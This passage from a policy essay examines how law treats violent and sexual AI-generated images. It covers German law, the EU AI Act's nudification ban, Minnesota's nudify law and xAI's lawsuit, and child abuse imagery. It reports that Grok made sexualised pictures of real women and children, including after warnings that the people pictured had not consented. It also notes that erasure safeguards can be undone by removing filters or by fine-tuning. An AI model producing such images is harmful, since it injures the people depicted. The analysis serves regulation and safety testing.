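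Germany goes further and bans some depictions of violence that have no sexual content. Section 131 of its Criminal Code prohibits distributing depictions of cruel or inhuman violence that glorify or trivialise it, or that present its cruelty in a way that violates human dignity. Reporting on current events or history is exempt. The section originally covered only violence against humans, and in 1992 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this did not include the zombies in the horror film *The Evil Dead*. Parliament later added "human-like beings" to the section.

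The German rule addresses what many people dislike about violent pictures, but a developer could hardly enforce it by changing a model's weights, because the same image of an execution could glorify the killing on an extremist's website and condemn it in a museum.

### Whether violent pictures cause harm

California defended its law with psychological research, which the majority in *Brown* found unconvincing. The judges said the studies showed only correlations and that the measured effects were tiny, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing a violent game.

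Later research hasn't settled the question. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Those who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive. The association was about 0.08 after controls, where 1 is a perfect relationship. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), who published their analysis plan in advance, found no link among about 1,000 British teenagers. Any average effect on aggression is probably small, and looking at a single generated picture is much briefer than months of gaming.

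There is somewhat better evidence that violent images can distress people. Holman, Garfin and Silver (2014) surveyed 4,675 Americans after the Boston Marathon bombing. People who followed six or more hours of coverage a day reported higher acute stress than people directly exposed to the attack. Anxious people may have followed more coverage to begin with. Viewers also knew the bombing was real, so the result may not apply to pictures that people know are invented.

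The clearest harms from violent generated pictures come from deception and threats. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online and stock prices briefly fell. It showed a column of smoke and no injuries, so even a perfect gore filter would have missed it. In 2025 The New York Times reported that an Australian campaigner had received realistic generated pictures of herself hanged and on fire. Her case is a reason to restrict violent pictures of identifiable people, whatever one thinks about violent pictures in general.

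### News, history, film and games

Journalists and human-rights investigators need violent images, but they rarely need generated ones. In 2023, Amnesty International illustrated police abuses in Colombia with generated images, partly to protect real protesters, and withdrew them after critics said they undermined its credibility. Erasing violence from an image generator would do little harm to documentary work.

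A violence detector is more dangerous when it screens real footage than when it screens generated images. In 2017, YouTube's automated system for removing extremist material took down thousands of videos documenting the war in Syria. That year, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, based partly on execution videos from social media. A platform that reused an image generator's violence filter on uploads could destroy such evidence.

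Film, games and historical illustration provide a stronger case for letting a generator draw violence. A director may want a storyboard of a beach landing, and a teacher may want a picture of a slave revolt. A model that had unlearned "war", "conflict" and "weapons" could draw neither, and would make the past look more peaceful than it was. Most of this work doesn't need close-ups of wounds, though horror films may need them.

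OpenAI's hosted service seems to rely on a similar distinction, since it blocked most sexual test prompts, but for most violent ones it returned a picture that OpenAI considered safe.

### A narrower target

A developer could limit the target to realistic pictures that clearly show a person's body being mutilated or dismembered, or a body with similarly grave wounds. Unlike "violence", this definition describes something visible, so other people could check whether an edit had removed it.

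| Picture | Fits the benchmark's 16 attributes | Fits the narrower target |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing match | Yes, "fight" | No |
| City under bombardment, seen from a distance | Yes, "war" | No |
| Close-up of a beheading | Yes, "murder" | Yes |
| Waterboarding | Yes, "torture" | No |
| Amputation in an operating theatre | Arguably, "injury" | Yes, without an exception for medicine |

The waterboarding example shows the main weakness, since some of the worst acts of violence leave no visible wound. A developer could add a short list of such acts, much as English law does for pornography, and treat rape as sexual content. Threatening pictures of real people need a separate rule, because a picture of somebody's neighbour with a noose around her neck can be terrifying without gore.

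The medical example is easier to handle in a hosted service, where the operator can ask about the purpose or show a warning first. In an open model, suppressing gore would deprive surgeons and horror artists of some lawful pictures, but it would affect far fewer people than trying to erase all violence.

Existing methods may not suit this target. *Safe Latent Diffusion*'s weakest setting usually removed superficial blood splatters but left more severe injuries, the reverse of what a developer would want here. *UnsafeBench* found that several detectors did worse on generated pictures than on real ones. For Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, the F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, dropped from 0.83 to 0.73. A developer should therefore test a gore detector on generated wounds, and also test the edited model on boxing matches and battle scenes to check that it can still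 draw them.

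## Whether consent can replace obscenity as the test

Many recent laws on sexual images apply when a picture shows a real person who did not agree to it, regardless of how offensive it is. This works better than obscenity law for fake nudes. A realistic nude portrait of a schoolteacher is probably too mild to be obscene under the *Miller* test, but it can still drive her out of her job. Consent also looks easier to establish than community standards, since the person shown knows whether she agreed.

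### The Grok affair

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode. A reporter for The Verge used it to make a video of Taylor Swift at a festival, and the video showed Swift topless, though the reporter had not asked for nudity. In late December, Musk's social network X let people edit pictures on the site with Grok. Users replied to women's photographs with requests to put them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly.

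The estimate of 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, comes from this period. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) adds that these made up about 65% of the pictures in the study and averaged 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 appeared to show children. The Center counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and did not examine the prompts, so it could not tell how many of the people were real or had consented.

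Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. That month the British media regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February. By then X had said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Reuters tested this by having reporters upload photographs of themselves and one another, often warning Grok that the person pictured had not consented. Grok still produced sexualised pictures in 45 of the first 55 attempts.

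According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, five children brought a class action, two Arkansas families sued over pictures of their daughters, and a British member of parliament sued over fake images of herself. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims.

xAI says that in 2026 it has suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material, leading to 244 arrests. Minnesota treats these numbers as an admission of how much illegal material Grok makes. They could equally show that xAI catches a lot of it, and without knowing how much it misses, nobody can tell which reading is closer to the truth.

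### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, concerning intimate pictures made without consent and child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The ban on intimate pictures covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". For a picture $x$, this gives the labelling rule

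$$\text{covered}(x) = R \times N \times B \times (1 - C)$$

where $R$ is 1 if the person looks realistic, $N$ is 1 if the person is identifiable, $B$ is 1 if the picture shows a listed body part or explicit sexual activity, and $C$ is 1 if the person consented to the making of that picture. Nobody has to judge prurience or offensiveness, so the two hypothetical towns would have to reach the same answer.

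Recital 12, part of the preamble that explains the ban, lists the body parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. *Haste Makes Waste?* used almost the same list with NudeNet, so a developer can estimate $B$ with existing detectors, although these detectors make mistakes.

Recital 12 excludes nude pictures of imaginary people, for which $N$ is 0, and cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, for which $R$ is 0. Realism depends on the person and not the setting, so a believable nude of a politician on the moon would count as realistic. Non-realistic artistic nudes are also outside the ban, but artistic merit alone doesn't exempt a picture. The ban covers a serious artist's photorealistic generated nude of an unwilling sitter, even if the work has serious value that might protect it under *Miller*.

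The ban covers edits that make an already intimate picture more explicit, but not edits that leave the amount of exposure unchanged, such as brightening an existing nude photograph. Doctors may make an exception for a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

Much of what angered people about Grok falls outside these rules. Recital 12 excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no explicit sexual activity. If someone makes a fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, she would have to rely on other laws.

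A company breaks the ban if it markets an AI system intended for making the forbidden pictures. A company with a general image generator breaks it if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get them without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Businesses and other professional users break it only if they use a system to make such pictures on purpose, so generating a nude by accident does not break the ban. Fines for banned practices under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

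The AI Act doesn't impose duties on people who use AI for purely personal reasons. So if a teenager uses AI to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude, the only law that might apply to the teenager is national criminal law.

Recital 12's examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training (teaching a model to decline certain requests), controls on prompts and outputs, content classifiers, limits on use, detection of abuse, and a way for people to report pictures. Unlearning and concept erasure are not listed, but the list is open-ended and a company could use either. The safeguards it chooses must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk. The regulation sets no percentage for a sufficient reduction. The AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on banned practices, which may suggest how much is enough, but only the courts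 can give a binding answer.

### Minnesota's ban on the tool

Minnesota's law grew out of the same complaint but doesn't use consent as its test. Three women told a legislative committee that a man they had trusted for years had made pornographic pictures of them and dozens of others. One said she had never taken or exchanged a nude photograph. CNBC had reported in 2025 that the man had apparently broken no law, because the women were adults and he did not seem to have distributed the pictures. Legislators responded with a law that targets the software used to make such pictures.

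The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture. To nudify a picture of an identifiable individual is to show an intimate part that the original did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to that individual. The law exempts software that requires substantial technological or artistic skill to use. Victims can sue for up to three times their losses, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

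The law has no exception for consent. The state argues that it doesn't need one, because an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take a photograph. That is a fair answer for most people, but a weaker one for an adult performer who wants to sell generated pictures of herself.

The law takes its definition of intimate parts from the state's sexual assault statutes. The Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) lists them as the "primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being". The list is sensible for deciding where touching someone may be an assault, but as a limit on what pictures may show, it covers a great deal of swimwear and, read literally, men's chests. NudeNet has no label for an inner thigh, so a developer applying this definition would need a different detector.

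The table applies both definitions to photorealistic pictures that a user makes with an ordinary AI service, without special skill.

| Picture | EU definition | Minnesota definition |
|---|---|---|
| Nude of a colleague who did not agree | Covered | Covered |
| Nude of the user, at the user's own request | Not covered | Covered |
| Fully clothed colleague put into an ordinary bikini, without consent | Not covered | Covered if it shows the inner thigh |
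| Male politician with his shirt removed | Not covered | Probably covered if people would believe it |
| Nude of an imaginary adult | Not covered | Not covered |

xAI's lawsuit concentrates on rows like the second and fourth. According to MPR News (2026), its complaint says that the law bans "humorous, scientific, artistic, satirical or innocuous images". One of the company's examples is a male politician redrawn as a shirtless strongman.

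The state answers that a swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo differs from a clothed man whom software puts into one. It reads the law as protecting people's choice of which body parts to show, whether or not the resulting image is nude. This is a good argument for including the inner thigh in the law, and the same rule would protect the women in bikinis whom the EU ban leaves out.

The state's answer about the strongman is weaker. It says that people remain free to make the picture in Photoshop, which implies that Grok may not make it for them. It also says the law exempts all parody because a reasonable person would not believe a parody. But a picture of a politician without his shirt is believable, and the joke may depend on people believing the picture.

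News reports from August to October 2026 conflict on whether the law was in force, mainly because its status kept changing. xAI sued on 27 July. It asked the court to bar enforcement before the law took effect on 1 August, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. On 4 September he refused a longer injunction, saying that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (Miller, 2026) reports that by 9 September Frank had also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal.

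The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, then put the law on hold for the appeal, which Frank had refused to do. MPR News reported the order on 2 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS Minnesota, describes it as a single sentence without reasons. The law had been enforceable for about two months. It still had some effect. According to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), Grok had already changed in Minnesota before the September ruling.

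None of these rulings settles whether the law violates the First Amendment. Frank expressly left the question open, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026), and the appeals court gave no reasons for its decision.

The state's brief cites *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent. The brief overstates the ruling by calling such images constitutionally unprotected. The court applied the strictest test for restrictions on speech, which the ban passed partly because it was narrow. A prosecutor had to show, among other things, that the defendant knew or should have known that the person depicted did not consent. The nudification law has no such requirement, so *Casillas* supports the law's aim more than its wording.

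### American and British rules on making and sharing

The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable adult without consent, including a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. For forgeries of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it, and the law excludes matters of public concern. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't regulate image generators, and a person who makes a fake nude and keeps it commits no crime under the Act.

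xAI told the court that laws like this one make Minnesota's ban unnecessary. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that relying on them is like setting out buckets instead of fixing a leak. Somebody has to find a picture before a platform can remove it, and more than half of victims don't know who made theirs, according to testimony the state cites. But the leak is only fixable for services within the state's reach, and no state can recall software from a laptop.

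In England and Wales, sharing a real or fake intimate picture of someone without their consent became a specific crime in January 2024. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create a fake one of an adult without consent, or to ask somebody else to. The definition of an intimate picture includes people in their underwear, which brings it closer to what Grok's users were requesting. A defendant who reasonably believed that the person consented is not guilty. A court can examine that belief by asking what the two people said to each other, but an image generator usually has only what one of them typed.

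### Sexual images of children

Consent is no defence for sexual images of children, and American courts don't require such images to be obscene. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), a jury acquitted a Manhattan bookseller of promoting obscene films of boys but convicted him over the same films under a law that did not require obscenity. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that making the films abuses the children and leaves a permanent record of the abuse, regardless of whether the average viewer finds the films prurient or whether they have some artistic value.

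The reasoning in *Ferber* applies only when a real child was used to make the image. In *Ashcroft*, the same court declined to extend it to wholly synthetic images that are not obscene, because their production had no victim. Minnesota's brief cites *Ferber* for the claim that AI-generated pornographic images of children have no First Amendment protection at all, which is too broad after *Ashcroft*.

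The justices in *Ashcroft* did not rule on pictures made by altering an innocent photograph of a real child, but remarked that these are closer to *Ferber* because they involve real children's interests. Several appeals courts have since upheld convictions for such pictures. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had put his half-sister's face on a picture of adults having sex. The court treated the picture as speech but thought the government had a strong enough reason to punish it. This precedent helps Minnesota where Grok edits photographs of actual children, but it has little bearing on pictures of shirtless politicians.

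European law doesn't make the same exception for imaginary children. The European Union ban covers AI systems that make sexual images of children, "including wholly or partially synthetic material", even if no identifiable child is shown. English law has treated realistic fakes, or "pseudo-photographs", much like photographs since 1994.

These differences matter less to a developer than to a court. Nobody has a good business reason to let a model draw realistic sexual images of children, so developers can apply the strictest rule everywhere. Testing has been harder because checking whether a model can make such images may itself be a crime. The European ban does not apply where national law provides a defence, and recital 13 mentions testing a system's compliance as a legitimate use. Creţu and colleagues, however, had to use a harmless stand-in concept to measure the effect of filtering.

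### Two identical pictures

Suppose a woman asks for a sexual image of herself, and a former boyfriend makes an identical one from a holiday photograph without her consent. A consent rule would allow the first image and prohibit the second. A detector that uses only the pixels would classify both the same way, so it would be wrong about one of them.

Let $q$ be the share of pictures with exactly these pixels that somebody made without consent. A detector that blocks them all is wrong about a share $1-q$, and one that allows them all is wrong about a share $q$. The lowest possible error rate is therefore

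$$\min(q,\ 1-q)$$

Few pictures are identical in practice, but a detector still can't sort them by consent if their appearance gives no clue about it. Suppose that users ask a service to undress 1,000 photographs and that 950 of the people shown have not agreed. Nearly everybody would block all the requests, even though this wrongs the 50 people who wanted the pictures, because allowing them all would wrong the 950 who didn't. A better detector couldn't make an exception for the 50, because the photographs don't show who agreed.

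Minnesota's law in effect bars developers from making an exception for consensual nudified images. The state says in its brief that the vast majority of nudified images are not consensual. The European ban does distinguish between the two, but it puts the burden of proof on services made for intimate pictures, which must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

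An image-editing service could ask the person in the photograph to appear on camera and approve the specific edit. This would stop most strangers and former partners, but it would not reveal whether someone off camera was telling her to agree. The service would also need to store a record linking her face to a request for nudity, which could harm her if it leaked. Consent to making a picture also isn't consent to sharing it. If she sends the approved picture to her boyfriend and he posts it after they separate, he has shared it without her consent, even though the file hasn't changed.

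In the Reuters test, Grok often made the pictures even after being warned that the people in them had not consented. The reporters had in fact agreed to take part, so a service that believed their warnings would have refused consensual pictures. Refusing would still have been right, because the service could not have known that the warnings were false.

It can also be impossible to tell from an image alone whom it depicts. A model may invent a face that resembles a real person, and a user can post a nude of an imaginary woman with a real woman's name beneath it. Minnesota's law covers people whom others can identify from personal information displayed with an image, so adding a caption could change the image's legal status.

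Consent still has an advantage over obscenity here, because a service that doesn't know whether a particular person agreed can at least ask her.

A consent rule does not cover most of the pictures that worry parents, because ordinary pornography with imaginary adults involves no real person who could refuse. A country that wants to keep it from children still needs a rule about sexual content, such as the age checks that the US Supreme Court upheld in *Paxton*. Consent can therefore replace obscenity as the test where a picture injures the person it shows, but it does little to settle the dispute about pornography.

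### What erasure can add

Erasure cannot separate consensual nudes from nonconsensual ones, because it happens before anyone has uploaded a photograph or agreed to anything. A model that cannot draw naked bodies cannot make a nude for either the woman in the example or her former boyfriend. Neither law requires a general image generator to offer consensual nudes, though, so a developer can lawfully remove them too.

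A hosted service can allow nude pictures of imaginary adults but refuse to undress any photograph that a user uploads. This fits the purpose of the new laws better than erasing nudity from the model would, and it still lets artists make nudes that don't depict a real person. Erasure could serve as a second barrier for requests that the service fails to refuse.

Erasing people's names from an image generator would achieve little, because a nudification tool doesn't need to know who someone is. The user uploads a photograph that already shows the face, and the model generates only the body.

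Erasure is more useful for open-weight models, because people who run a model at home can leave out most of the safeguards in recital 12. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices, although a developer who publishes only weights might argue that it has released a model and not yet an "AI system". Under recital 12, the reasonable response to misuse may differ for open releases.

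Under both laws, it also matters how much work the user has to do. The European Union looks at what users can obtain without "significant technical modification", and the Minnesota Legislature exempts software that requires substantial skill. Deleting a separate safety filter is so easy that it probably meets neither standard. Replacing an edited text encoder with the original may also be too easy, which is a reason not to rely on AdvUnlearn, DES or TEA alone. Undoing an edit to the image network is more likely to meet the standards if users have to collect pictures and retrain the model.

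Even that claim could fail. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that erased concepts often return after ordinary fine-tuning, and once someone has retrained a model, others can download it without any skill. A court would then have to decide whether the relevant work is the first person's retraining or a later user's download.

A developer's liability for residual failures would also differ under the two laws. TechSpot reported xAI's calculation that 100,000 nudified pictures could expose a company to $50 billion in penalties in Minnesota. An edit that prevented 99% of them would still leave 1,000 pictures and up to $500 million in penalties, because Minnesota's law has no exception for reasonable effort. In the EU, the same edit might be good evidence that the safeguards were adequate, as long as it matched what other developers could achieve.

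To use erasure as evidence under these laws, a developer would need different tests from those in most erasure papers. The I2P benchmark and the main sets of hostile prompts test pictures generated from text. The developer would instead start with photographs of clothed adults who had agreed to take part, prompt the model to undress them, and count any body parts in the results that are on the relevant legal list. The developer would then repeat the test after easy modifications, such as removing a filter, restoring the old text encoder or loading a third-party add-on.
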